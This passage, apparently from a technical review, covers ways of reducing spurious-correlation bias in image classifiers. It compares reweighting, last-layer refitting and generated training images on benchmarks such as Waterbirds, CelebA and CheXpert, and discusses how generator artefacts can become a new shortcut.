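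The size adjustment adds C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g images, because small groups lose more accuracy between training and testing. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, the added term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Plain weighting is competitive if the engineer tunes the penalty and the stopping time. In a wider search over these settings, sampling each group equally often gave 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO.

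### Refitting the last layer on balanced photographs

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), the last-layer method of Kirichenko and colleagues, starts from their finding that a biased network has usually learned to recognise the bird anyway. It needs group labels only for a small second set of images:

1. Train a network on the full training set in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest, which turns each image into a list of features.
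3. From a separate set with known groups, keep all of the smallest group and draw equally many images at random from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer to these images by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random draws and average the resulting layers.

The only setting to tune is the strength of the penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it using half of the validation images, then refitted the layer on all of them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Ordinary training on a balanced version of Waterbirds had given 91.9%, so a generator has little room to improve on rebalanced real images on this benchmark.

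The second set should contain images the network hasn't trained on, since it may have memorised the rare ones it has seen. It should also be better balanced than the first. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance of both sets and found that refitting helped substantially only when the second was more balanced. Their experiments didn't support their initial expectation that refitting would reduce bias by itself.

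DFR can also fail when the network loses the right feature before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore selects features from every layer, which raised worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Training without group labels

If nobody has recorded the backgrounds, the network's own mistakes give a clue to them. A network that relies on water will be unsure about a waterbird on land. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns this into weights. It sets aside part of the training data, trains a network on the rest, and refits the last layer on the images set aside. As Hill and colleagues explain, each of these images gets a weight proportional to

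β_y · e^(−γp).

In this formula, p is the probability that the first network assigns to the correct label, β_y is one divided by the number of set-aside images with that label, and γ controls how much more weight AFR gives to images with low p. Suppose p is 0.95 for a typical waterbird on water and 0.10 for one on land. With γ = 3.5, the image on land gets about 20 times the weight of the image on water. The exact weights in the example of 1,000 birds differ by a factor of 19, so AFR would come close to them without background labels.

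That depends on choosing γ well. When γ is zero, AFR only balances the labels, and when it is very high, AFR trains almost entirely on the network's worst mistakes. The engineer tries several values and keeps the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set, so someone has to label the groups in that set. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, almost all methods that train without group labels still use them for tuning. They argue that anyone who has such labels should also train on them.

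### Results in 2025 and 2026

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, list these worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Images that need group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | none | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| group DRO | training and validation | 90.6% | 89.3% |
| DFR, refitted on training images | training and validation | 90.2% | 80.7% |
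| AFR | validation | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| POTER | validation | 90.9% | 90.4% |

POTER, the paper's own method, compares each training image with validation images from the rare groups and gives more weight to those that resemble them. On Waterbirds, the average weight was 10.19 for waterbirds on land and 0.31 for landbirds on land. Weights also varied within groups. A waterbird photographed against both water and land received more weight than one on open water.

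Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, combine a worst-group loss with a penalty on features that differ between backgrounds within the same class. They report 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. Their table lists group DRO at 78.6% on Waterbirds, a figure taken from a 2023 benchmark. Jo and colleagues' table lists it 12 points higher, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little.

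Wrong labels are a more serious threat. In the example of 1,000 birds, if one label in ten were wrong, about 48 of the 475 landbirds on land would be labelled "waterbird". They would outnumber the genuine waterbirds on land by two to one and receive the same high weight. When Jo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels in Waterbirds, group DRO fell from 90.6% to 72.9%. AFR fell from 88.3% to 58.7% because a mislabelled image looks like a difficult one. POTER fell only to 89.4%. A generator conditioned on the same labels would also learn "waterbird on land" mostly from pictures of landbirds.

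### What rebalancing cannot add

Giving a photograph a weight of 10 makes it count ten times, but it doesn't add any new birds or poses. If all 25 waterbirds on land are ducks, the weighted group contains the equivalent of 250 ducks and no gulls. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) makes this objection to group DRO and DFR, and adds that the groups become even smaller when there are several spurious features. A generator might do better by taking gulls from the photographs on water and putting them on land.

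Supporters of rebalancing can answer that the network also learns about gulls from the photographs on water. DFR relies on this. It freezes layers that were trained on every image, so it needs the rare photographs only to set the last layer. The argument is weaker if the network has no pretraining and the rare groups are tiny.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested such conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images. At a bias level of 0.98, each rare group had eight images for training and two for validation. Exact weights would be 0.51 and 25, with an effective sample size of 63. The exception was a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, whose smallest group had 93 training images. The networks started from random settings, and worst-group accuracy was as follows:

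| Task | Spurious feature | Ordinary | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dark or bright square | background brightness | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% |
| smiling or not | watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% |
| blond or not | sex | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| cancer or healthy tissue | hospital's colour cast | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% |
| stage of follicle | size of follicle | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

With eight rare images per group, the gains from DFR and group DRO were erratic, and on the blond-hair task they almost vanished. With 93, both methods worked fairly well. The comparison puts both methods at some disadvantage, because Delzer and Bender refitted DFR's last layer on images the network had already seen and applied group DRO only after ordinary training. Tuning was also unreliable, since accuracy on a group of two validation images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

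In the same study, adding counterfactual images from a diffusion model trained on the same biased data gave the highest average accuracy across groups on six of nine datasets. However, Delzer and Bender used a classifier trained on balanced data, as a stand-in for a human expert, to decide which of those images to keep.

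## Whether classifiers trained on generated images work on real ones

In Puli and colleagues' X-ray experiment, the classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2's images did far better on generated X-rays than on real ones. The generated X-rays may have kept the spurious correlation, or they may have looked too different from real ones for the classifier to work on both. Ordinary benchmarks can help separate these explanations because their training and test images have the same mixture of labels and backgrounds. Keeping a correlation does no harm there, so if a classifier trained on generated images loses accuracy, the cause is some other fault in those images.

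### The Classification Accuracy Score

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, tested both PixelCNN and VQ-VAE-2 in this way:

1. Take a generator trained on a labelled image collection, with the label as an input.
2. Replace every training image with a generated image of the same class.
3. Train a standard classifier on the replacements alone.
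4. Test the classifier on real images.

The accuracy in the last step is called the Classification Accuracy Score (CAS). If the generator's distribution of images given a label, p(x | y), matched the real one, then by Bayes' rule a classifier trained on its samples would make the same predictions as one trained on real photographs, apart from chance variation.

A high score is weaker evidence than a low one. A generator that had memorised its training set would score as well as the real images. One that mixed perfect images with pure noise could in principle do the same, because the noise resembles no test photograph. Memorisation probably doesn't explain VQ-VAE-2's score, since Razavi and colleagues found that its priors fitted unseen photographs almost as well as training photographs. The average loss for the top codes was 3.41 on unseen photographs and 3.40 on training photographs, and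 for the bottom codes it was 3.45 on both.

For ImageNet, Ravuri and Vinyals trained a ResNet-50 classifier on 256×256-pixel images. Top-1 accuracy is how often the classifier's first choice is correct, and top-5 accuracy is how often the right class is among its five best guesses. BigGAN-deep is a deeper version of BigGAN.

| Training images | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| real photographs | 73.09% | 91.47% |
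| real photographs, compressed and rebuilt by VQ-VAE-2 | 69.90% | 89.46% |
| VQ-VAE-2 samples | 54.83% | 77.59% |
| BigGAN-deep samples | 42.65% | 65.92% |

The paper's abstract reports that training on BigGAN-deep images lowered top-1 accuracy by 27.9% and top-5 accuracy by 41.6%. These are relative drops, and the abstract has them swapped. Top-1 accuracy fell by 41.6% and top-5 by 27.9%, which the table shows as losses of 30.4 and 25.6 percentage points.

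A classifier loses about 3 points of accuracy when it trains on photographs that VQ-VAE-2 has compressed and rebuilt instead of the originals. It loses another 15 points when the codes come from the priors rather than from real photographs. A better prior could therefore recover most of the loss without any change to the encoder or decoder.

Razavi and colleagues tested the effect of compression by passing real test photographs through VQ-VAE-2's encoder and decoder before giving them to the classifier trained on its samples. Top-1 accuracy rose from 54.83% to 58.74%, because the samples lack fine detail and noise, and compression removes these from the test photographs too. An engineer could do the same with every incoming picture, provided that the label doesn't depend on the lost detail, as it might on an X-ray.

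Another autoregressive model, HAM, shares VQ-VAE-2's advantage over BigGAN-deep. At 128×128 pixels, a classifier trained on HAM's images scored 54.05%, compared with 40.64% for one trained on BigGAN-deep's images and 68.82% for one trained on real photographs.

PixelCNN did worse on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs in ten classes:

| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| real photographs | 92.58% |
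| samples from a conditional GAN | 76.35% |
| samples from PixelIQN, a later autoregressive model | 74.26% |
| samples from BigGAN | 71.87% |
| samples from PixelCNN | 64.02% |

Training a classifier on PixelCNN's samples instead of real images raised its error rate from 7.4% to 36.0%. The fault could lie in the sampling or in what the model had learned, and Ravuri and Vinyals could check because PixelCNN gives an exact probability for any image. They calculated p(x | y) for each of the ten classes and used Bayes' rule to choose the most probable class. This was 60.05% accurate, slightly below the 64.0% of the classifier trained on samples, so the problem was in what the model had learned about the classes. That is consistent with PixelCNN's training, because the label contributes little to the likelihood it maximises. A nuisance feature such as a land or water background contributes even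 less.

### Failures that averages and quality scores hide

The average ImageNet accuracy does not show failures in individual classes. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognised none of the real test photographs of balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas. In six classes, including red fox and strawberry, it slightly outperformed the classifier trained on real photographs. The classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2's images recognised some photographs in every class. It outperformed the classifier trained on real photographs in 31 classes and the one trained on BigGAN-deep's images in 87.6% of all classes. Compared with the classifier trained on real photographs, it did worst on guillotine and fur coat.

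A debiasing project would need the same breakdown by group, since a generator may draw three groups well and fail on waterbirds on land.

The usual measures of image quality do not reveal these problems. The Inception score, for which higher is better, relies on the predictions of an existing ImageNet classifier. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares that network's features for real images and generated ones:

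FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariances, and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower is better. Ravuri and Vinyals compared both measures with the accuracy that each set of images gave:

| Training images | Inception score | FID | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.20 | 339 | 20.8 | 5.1% |
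| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.00 | 215 | 7.4 | 39.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.50 | 109 | 11.8 | 42.7% |
| VQ-VAE-2 samples | 43 | 38.1 | 54.8% |
| rebuilt photographs | 204 | 8.7 | 69.9% |
| real photographs | 332 | 2.5 | 73.1% |

Truncation keeps BigGAN-deep's input noise close to its average, and a low setting gives clean, typical images with little variety. At a setting of 0.20, the images had a higher Inception score than real photographs, but a classifier trained on them was right only 5% of the time. Across the truncation settings, higher Inception scores tended to go with lower top-1 accuracy (correlation −0.86). The correlation between accuracy and FID was only 0.16.

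The Inception score doesn't measure variety within a class, so a thousand nearly identical images of an ostrich can score well. FID partly measures variety, but both measures give VQ-VAE-2 worse scores because its images are slightly blurry. BigGAN-deep's images at truncation 1.00 have a better FID than VQ-VAE-2's reconstructions of real photographs, even though the reconstructions look almost identical to the originals.

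### Adding generated images to real photographs

Ravuri and Vinyals also trained classifiers on the real ImageNet photographs plus 25%, 50% or 100% as many generated images. A classifier trained on the real photographs alone had a top-5 accuracy of 92.97%. Adding BigGAN-deep images made at some of the lowest truncation settings raised accuracy by roughly 0.2 points. Adding any of the other generated images, including VQ-VAE-2's, lowered it.

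When generated images are added to real photographs, the models rank in nearly the reverse order from when the images replace the photographs. The low-variety images that were useless as a training set on their own were the only ones that helped as an addition. Ravuri and Vinyals suggest they helped because their quality was higher. The real photographs already supply variety, so high-quality additions do little harm even if they lack it, whereas flawed images teach the classifier false patterns.

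Debiasing falls between these cases. A rare group with 56 real photographs has little variety, so the generated images have to add variety and also be accurate.

### Why a low score does not rule out debiasing

CAS measures average accuracy on test images with the same correlations as the training images, so it doesn't measure resistance to spurious features. Suppose 95% of test birds stand on their usual background, and an ordinary classifier gets 97% of these right but only 30% of the others. Its average accuracy is 93.7%. A second classifier, trained on mediocre generated images in which the background varies independently of the bird, gets 75% right in every group. Its average accuracy is almost 19 points lower than the first classifier's, but its worst-group accuracy is 45 points higher.

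These figures are invented, but they show how good a generator has to be. A classifier that is equally accurate in all groups improves on ordinary training once it exceeds ordinary training's worst-group accuracy, which is easier when the bias is severe. This is consistent with PixelCNN's success on Puli and colleagues' coloured digits, where ordinary training scored 10%. On Waterbirds, ordinary training often reaches 60% to 75%, and refitting the last layer on balanced real photographs has reached 92.9%, so a generator has to be much better to be worth using.

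A generator can also get a high score without removing any bias, because one that copied a biased training set exactly would score the same as the real photographs.

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, used photographs from SpuCo Animals, a dataset of dogs and birds whose type correlates with the background, at bias levels from 0.95 to 0.999. Ordinary training on the biased photographs gave a worst-group accuracy of 30.6%, while training only on balanced images from Stable Diffusion gave 51.2%. Accuracy averaged over the groups rose from 68.1% to 77.0%. Imperfect images can therefore help, at least when the generator was trained on outside data.

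### Later generators

On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained on images from diffusion models are now nearly as accurate as those trained on real photographs. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a CAS of 91.6%, compared with 92.5% for real photographs. The classifier differs from the one that Ravuri and Vinyals used, but the scores for real photographs are almost the same, so the results can be roughly compared. The loss in accuracy from training on generated images was 28.6 points with PixelCNN and is 0.9 points here.

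In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023), Azizi and colleagues adapted a large text-to-image model to ImageNet, a harder dataset. A classifier trained only on the generated images reached 64.96% accuracy on real ones when the generated images were 256×256 pixels, and 69.24% when they were 1024×1024. When they added an equal number of generated images to ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs, accuracy rose for every classifier they tested. The losses that Ravuri and Vinyals found in 2019 were therefore due to the limitations of the generators available then.

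Newer text-to-image models aren't automatically better for this purpose. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, tested thirteen of them, released between 2022 and 2025. They asked each for 500 images in each of 200 ImageNet classes, using the class name as the prompt, and trained ResNet-50 on the results. They then tested each classifier on real photographs and on fresh images from its own generator:

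| Source of training images | Year | Real test images | Generated test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| real photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The newer models follow prompts more closely and make more attractive pictures, but they show each class with little variety, often with the object in the centre and a plain or blurred background. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured this variety by counting how many real photographs had a generated image nearby in a feature space. Classifiers were better when trained on images from models that covered more of the real photographs. More detailed prompts increased variety and raised accuracy, but those prompts were captions taken from real photographs, which an engineer may not have for a rare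 group.

Generated images were also weak in fine texture. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained some classifiers on depth maps, which keep shape but remove colour and texture, and others on 9×9-pixel patches, which show texture but little shape. The gap between real and generated training images was much smaller for the depth maps. Detailed captions hardly improved texture.

Compression removes some of the texture. Like VQ-VAE-2, these models generate a compressed version of an image and then decode it. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed the real photographs through three of the models' encoders and decoders and trained on the results, accuracy fell from 73.0% to between 69.7% and 70.6%. VQ-VAE-2 had lowered the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers by about the same amount in 2019. The drop was much larger for classifiers that saw only fine detail, from 51.6% to about 37%.

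How much generator artefacts matter depends on the task. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) describes an experiment that added these artefacts to real photographs in increasing amounts. Any amount lowered accuracy at telling aircraft models apart, but accuracy on ImageNet didn't fall much until the distortion was fairly strong. A debiased classifier that has to find a small shadow on a lung faces a task closer to the aircraft one.

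In tests on pictures of injuries and welds, adding images from several generators didn't consistently beat AugMix, a simpler method that distorts and blends existing photographs (*Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, 2026). One likely reason is that the generated images added few difficult cases. Classifiers trained on real data recognised between 11% and 45% more of the hand-picked generated examples than of the real ones.

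### Artefacts as a new shortcut

Generated images usually carry traces of their origin that a network can detect. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a ResNet-50 identified with 100% accuracy which of four generators had made an image, and it remained accurate when the images were moderately corrupted. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) captioned 10,400 real photographs of big cats and bears and had four current generators recreate them from the captions. A network could tell the photographs from the recreations almost perfectly, although many recreations looked like photographs to people.

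These traces can undo debiasing when real and generated images share a training set, as in the earlier example of generated birds. Take 1,000 real digits, half of them zeros and half ones, at a bias level of 0.95, with zeros usually red and ones usually green. An engineer evens out the four groups by generating images only for the rare ones:

| Group | Real | Generated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
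| red zero | 475 | 0 | 475 |
| green zero | 25 | 450 | 475 |
| red one | 25 | 450 | 475 |
| green one | 475 | 0 | 475 |

Colour alone now predicts the label correctly half the time, as does the presence of artefacts alone, but together they nearly determine it. Red means zero in a real image and one in a generated image. This rule is right on 950 of the real images and all 900 generated ones, or 97.4% of the set, without using the digit's shape. Even if the classifier recognised the source of only 90% of the images in each group, it would be right 88% of the time.

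The classifier will later receive only real images, so it will apply its rule for real images, that red digits are 0s, and misclassify every green 0 and every red 1. Training on the generated images will not have stopped it from relying on color.

A network can learn to classify generated images correctly and real ones incorrectly. Odunlami and colleagues trained networks on correctly labelled generated images and wrongly labelled real ones. One misclassified 99.25% of real images but at most 0.5% of generated ones. They had to use wrong labels to get this result, however. When they trained 90 different networks on correctly labelled generated images alone, those that were more accurate on generated test images also tended to be more accurate on real ones. For one generator, accuracy on generated images explained 92% of the variation in accuracy on real ones.

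That correlation holds among classifiers trained on the same generator's images. It doesn't help in choosing a generator, since in Adamkiewicz and colleagues' results, classifiers trained on Qwen-Image's images had almost the highest accuracy on images from that generator and the lowest on real photographs.

The shortcut is also harder to learn than plain colour, because neither colour nor artefacts help alone and the network has to combine them. Sauer and Geiger kept all the real digits in their training set, and their classifier still scored 95.1% on coloured MNIST. Whether a classifier learns the shortcut therefore has to be measured in each case.

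Qraitem and colleagues prove that the opportunity always exists in datasets of this kind as long as all the biased real images stay in the training set with their original weights. For any choice of generated images,

p(y | n, source) ≠ p(y).

In the example, 95% of the real red digits are zeros, and no number of generated images can change that.

On SpuCo Animals, they compared three ways of using the same number of generated images. These are the worst-group accuracies:

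| Use of the generated images | Real test images | Generated test images |
|---|---|---|
| added to the rare groups until all groups are equal | 59.5% | 68.7% |
| added as a balanced set | 48.9% | 80.7% |
| used for training first, followed by real images alone | 72.6% | 89.2% |

All three methods beat the 30.6% of ordinary training, so mixing the sources did help. The balanced addition has the widest gap between real and generated test images. Such a gap would arise if the network judged real images partly by their background and generated ones by the animal, although ordinary differences in appearance could also contribute.

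Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) tested for the shortcut directly in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*. Using everyday photographs of people, they tried to stop classifiers from linking objects and settings to men or women. A diffusion model replaced the person in each photograph with a generated man or woman and left the surroundings unchanged. One training set combined the original photographs with versions in which the person's sex had changed. Another contained only edited photographs, with male and female versions of every scene.

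They then repainted a random body part, such as a hand, in each test photograph. This doesn't change anyone's sex, so the ratio of men to women in the classifier's answers should stay the same. The ratio fell from 3.7 to 1.5 for a ResNet-50 trained on the mixed set, and from 1.9 to 1.8 for one trained only on repainted people. The true ratio was 2.3.

The mixed set explains the direction of the change. Each photograph of a man had been repainted to show a woman. If the ratio of men to women was about the same in the training photographs as in the test photographs, about 70% of the repainted people were women, and the network had learned to treat traces of repainting as a sign of a woman.

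### Closing the shortcut

The route through the artefacts closes when the nuisance is independent of the label among the real images and also among the generated ones. Groups of equal size with an equal share of generated images in each satisfy this condition. In the digit example, the engineer could keep 25 real images in every group and add 450 generated ones:

| Group | Real | Generated | Total |
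|---|---|---|---|
| red zero | 25 | 450 | 475 |
| green zero | 25 | 450 | 475 |
| red one | 25 | 450 | 475 |
| green one | 25 | 450 | 475 |

Zeros now make up 25 of the 50 real red digits and 450 of the 900 generated ones. Knowing whether an image is real or generated no longer helps predict the label, and a classifier that ignores shape is right half the time. Giving each group the same share of generated images wouldn't be enough if the groups kept their original sizes, because colour would still predict the label in both real and generated images.

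This approach discards 900 real images. The engineer can keep them by weighting the real images and generating equal numbers for each group, although the effect of the weights can fade during long training. Training only on generated images also makes the generated share the same in every group, at 100%.

Hirota and colleagues' results show that this last solution can work with little loss of accuracy when most of each picture stays real. A ResNet-50 trained on their set in which every picture was partly repainted scored 66.0 for recognising objects, against 66.4 with the original photographs. A measure of how much it exaggerated the link between objects and sex fell from 13.4 to 7.5. Group DRO scored 64.1 for recognition and 11.4 for exaggeration. A classifier trained on pictures generated entirely by VQ-VAE-2 would lose more accuracy.

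Qraitem and colleagues' solution is to train the network on balanced generated images first and then on real ones, so that neither stage mixes the two. Reversing the order lowered the result on SpuCo Animals from 72.6% to 59.6%. The real images still contain the original bias, which the network may relearn in the second stage. Using group DRO or balanced sampling in that stage raised worst-group accuracy by about 3 points on average.

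In their experiments, balance in the generated images seems to have mattered more than fine quality, though the two comparisons come from different data. On one set of faces, worst-group accuracy was 58.9% with no generated images, 69.6% with generated images that had the same bias as the real ones, and 82.3% with balanced generated images. On another set of faces, heavy pixelation, blur and noise in the generated images lowered worst-group accuracy from 56.2% to 50.6%.

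*Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) describes a method that also trains on generated images first, but refits only the last layer in the second stage. The paper reports an average improvement of 2.4% over Qraitem and colleagues' method, and a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on Waterbirds with an adapted Stable Diffusion model.

With VQ-VAE-2, an engineer could also pass the real training photographs through the encoder and decoder, so that real and generated images have the same compression artifacts. This lowers accuracy by about 3 points, which is acceptable, but it can't hide the priors' mistakes, such as a bird with three legs. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, images from different generators remained just as easy to tell apart after a similar compression step.

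### The measurement that would decide the matter

A decisive test would start with a large collection of real photographs in which every group is well represented. The experimenter would remove photographs from the rare groups to create a chosen bias level and train VQ-VAE-2 on what remained, giving both the label and the nuisance to both priors. The photographs removed would stay hidden from the generator and the classifiers, except where the table calls for them. The same classifier would then train on each of these sets:

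| Training set | What its result would measure |
|---|---|
| the biased real photographs | the starting point |
| the biased real photographs, rebalanced by the best available method | the rival that generation has to beat |
| generated images with the original bias | the effect of replacing photographs with generated images |
| generated images with label and nuisance independent | the proposal |
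| balanced real photographs, compressed and rebuilt | the cost of compression |
| balanced real photographs | the ceiling |

The experimenter would choose all settings on real validation images and measure worst-group accuracy on real test images. Accuracy on generated images is too poor a guide, as Qwen-Image's 97.9% and 9.9% show. Repeating the test with 10, 50, 250 and 1,000 photographs in each rare group would show whether the generator can learn from a number of photographs that is too small for rebalancing to work.

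The proposal would succeed if its classifier had higher worst-group accuracy than one trained on the rebalanced photographs, by more than the variation between repeated runs. Comparing it with a classifier trained on generated images that kept the original bias would show how much randomising the nuisance helped. For any training set that mixed real and generated images, the experimenter could also repeat Hirota and colleagues' check by adding artefacts to the real test images and seeing whether the classifier's answers changed.

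Puli and colleagues ran part of this comparison, but they didn't train classifiers on rebuilt photographs or on generated images with the original bias. We therefore can't tell from their results how much of VQ-VAE-2's failure came from compression, from its priors or from a correlation that survived in the images. Training the extra classifiers would cost little, since Ravuri and Vinyals reported in 2019 that computing one CAS on ImageNet cost about $15.

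## What a generator can produce when a combination is rare, missing or unlabelled

At a bias level of 1, some pairs of label and nuisance never occur in the training images. Rebalancing fails in that case because the weight for an empty group is undefined. A conditional generator still returns an image for the missing pair, but the training data may not determine what that image looks like.

### A combination that never occurs

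Suppose every 0 in the training set is red and every 1 is green. Training improves the generator's red 0s and green 1s, but its output for "green 0" never enters the loss. Generators that respond to "green 0" with a green 0, a red 0 or a green 1 could all fit the training set equally well, and more images of red 0s and green 1s wouldn't distinguish between them.

A training set that contains only red 0s and green 1s does not determine PixelCNN's conditioning weights for a green 0. If each combination of digit and colour has its own entry in the conditioning vector, the weights for "green 0" are never trained. If digits and colours have separate entries, a layer adds one column of weights for the digit and one for the colour, which gives v₀ + v_green for a green 0. The training set constrains only v₀ + v_red and v₁ + v_green. Adding any vector a to v₀ and subtracting it from v_red leaves both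 sums unchanged but shifts v₀ + v_green by a.

Some red 1s would remove the freedom, because

v₀ + v_green = (v₀ + v_red) + (v₁ + v_green) − (v₁ + v_red),

and training would then constrain all three sums on the right. Three of the four groups determine the fourth, provided that digit and colour contribute separately. Later layers of a real network can still treat the new sum in an unexpected way.

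Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, build a classifier on a similar assumption. They suppose that the log-probability of an image is a sum of one term per attribute, plus a constant. For the digits, this would give

p(x | 0, green) ∝ p(x | 0, red) · p(x | 1, green) / p(x | 1, red).

They prove that their method extends to certain combinations absent from training, those in a type of affine hull of the combinations that are present. An affine hull contains every weighted sum of them whose weights add to 1, such as the 1 + 1 − 1 above. If training has only red 0s and green 1s, no such sum gives a green 0.

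Sauer and Geiger show the failure on coloured MNIST. They trained a β-VAE, a type of VAE intended to give each property of an image its own latent variable. Its latent space separated into clusters that matched those in the training data, and moving along either of its two axes changed shape and colour together. Adding more latent variables didn't solve the problem, and ordinary GANs behaved the same way. The evidence is one picture of the latent space and no measured failure rate, but it agrees with the argument from the weights.

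Sauer and Geiger's CGN can draw a green 0 by combining the outline it learned from 0s with the colour it learned from another digit. They built in the assumption that outline and colour are independent, which they could not have confirmed from the training digits.

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, prove that one such structure is sufficient. An additive decoder computes the image as a sum of parts, each of which depends on its own block of latent variables:

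f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

In their example, the training images show two balls at various heights, but never both high up. An additive decoder draws each ball separately and adds the two parts together, so once it has learned to draw each ball at every height, it can draw both high up. In their simulations, a non-additive decoder could not do this.

The theorem requires the model to reconstruct the training images exactly and the latent variables to vary continuously. The second condition excludes a digit label or a colour with ten fixed values. Lachapelle and colleagues note that additive decoders can't represent the masks that object-based models normally use to show one object hiding another. A bird hides the scenery behind it, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to Waterbirds either.

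Some generators do recombine features without any such structure. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, trained GANs and VAEs on synthetic images that contained only some of the possible combinations of features. The models reproduced only the training combinations when there were about 20 of them, but also generated new ones when there were about 80. The training sets held between 100,000 and a million images, so a shortage of images doesn't explain the difference. Waterbirds has four combinations in total and fully biased coloured MNIST has ten, both fewer than the 20 or so that the models merely copied. Zhao and colleagues did not test autoregressive models.

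The models produced new values of a single feature more easily. Those trained only on images with six dots generated images with between four and nine. When the training discs were 30% or 40% red, the generated ones were most often about 35% red, a value absent from the training set. This blending did not occur when the training values were 30% and 90%. A generator might therefore fill small gaps in a nuisance feature that varies by degree, such as the brightness of an X-ray, more readily than it could generate a waterbird on land when the training set has none.

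### Choosing the other variables

Most real images have more than two relevant properties. To add pleural effusion to a healthy person's chest X-ray, a generator also needs an age and a lung volume for the new image. Ibrahim and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them:

- Deterministic conditioning changes the chosen variable and keeps all the others.
- Undirected conditioning also redraws every associated variable, using its distribution given the new value.
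- Causal conditioning redraws only the variables that the changed one affects, according to a diagram of causes that the engineer supplies.

In the diagram for X-rays, age affects effusion, and both affect lung volume. If the original patient is young, deterministic conditioning adds the effusion and keeps the age and lung volume. Undirected conditioning resamples both, and since effusion is more common in older people, the patient tends to become older. Causal conditioning resamples the lung volume and keeps the age.

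They first tested the three methods on coloured digits generated by rules they had written. The digits varied in shape, stroke thickness, brightness, digit colour and background colour, and four diagrams specified how these properties were linked. In the simplest diagram, the digit affects both colours. The first three rows below give the log-likelihood of the resulting colour under the true rule, where higher is better. The last row measures an unwanted change in the digit.

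| Variable changed | Variable measured | Deterministic | Undirected | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| digit | digit colour | −2.56 | −1.52 | −1.51 |
| digit | background colour | −2.55 | −1.75 | −1.72 |
| digit colour | background colour | −1.15 | −2.12 | −1.14 |
| digit colour | digit | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |

Deterministic conditioning changed too little, while undirected conditioning changed too much. Causal conditioning was best or statistically tied for best in all four diagrams. But when Ibrahim and colleagues reversed the arrows in one diagram without changing the data, causal conditioning did as badly as the worse of the other two methods on every measure.

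A generator scores higher on these measures when it follows the rules behind the training data, but debiasing requires breaking one of those rules. If digit colour is the nuisance and the diagram includes an arrow from digit to colour, changing a 0 into a 1 also gives it the usual colour of a 1, so the new image repeats the spurious correlation. Deterministic conditioning would keep the old colour and produce the rare combination. An engineer using causal conditioning should therefore change the nuisance directly or leave it unconnected in the diagram, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with sex in their X-ray experiment.

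### Chest X-rays at five bias levels

The X-ray experiment used CheXpert, with about 187,000 images divided by patient into training, validation and test sets. To counter the artificial link between sex and effusion, Ibrahim and colleagues trained generators on the biased images and tried all three conditioning methods with both sampled and counterfactual images, which gives six results for every setting. With all labels available, the AUC on unbiased test images was as follows:

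| Bias level | No generated images | Lowest of the six | Highest of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.4% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| 0.8 | 86.4% | 87.2% | 88.0% |
| 0.9 | 85.1% | 83.5% | 86.7% |
| 0.95 | 81.8% | 82.2% | 84.3% |
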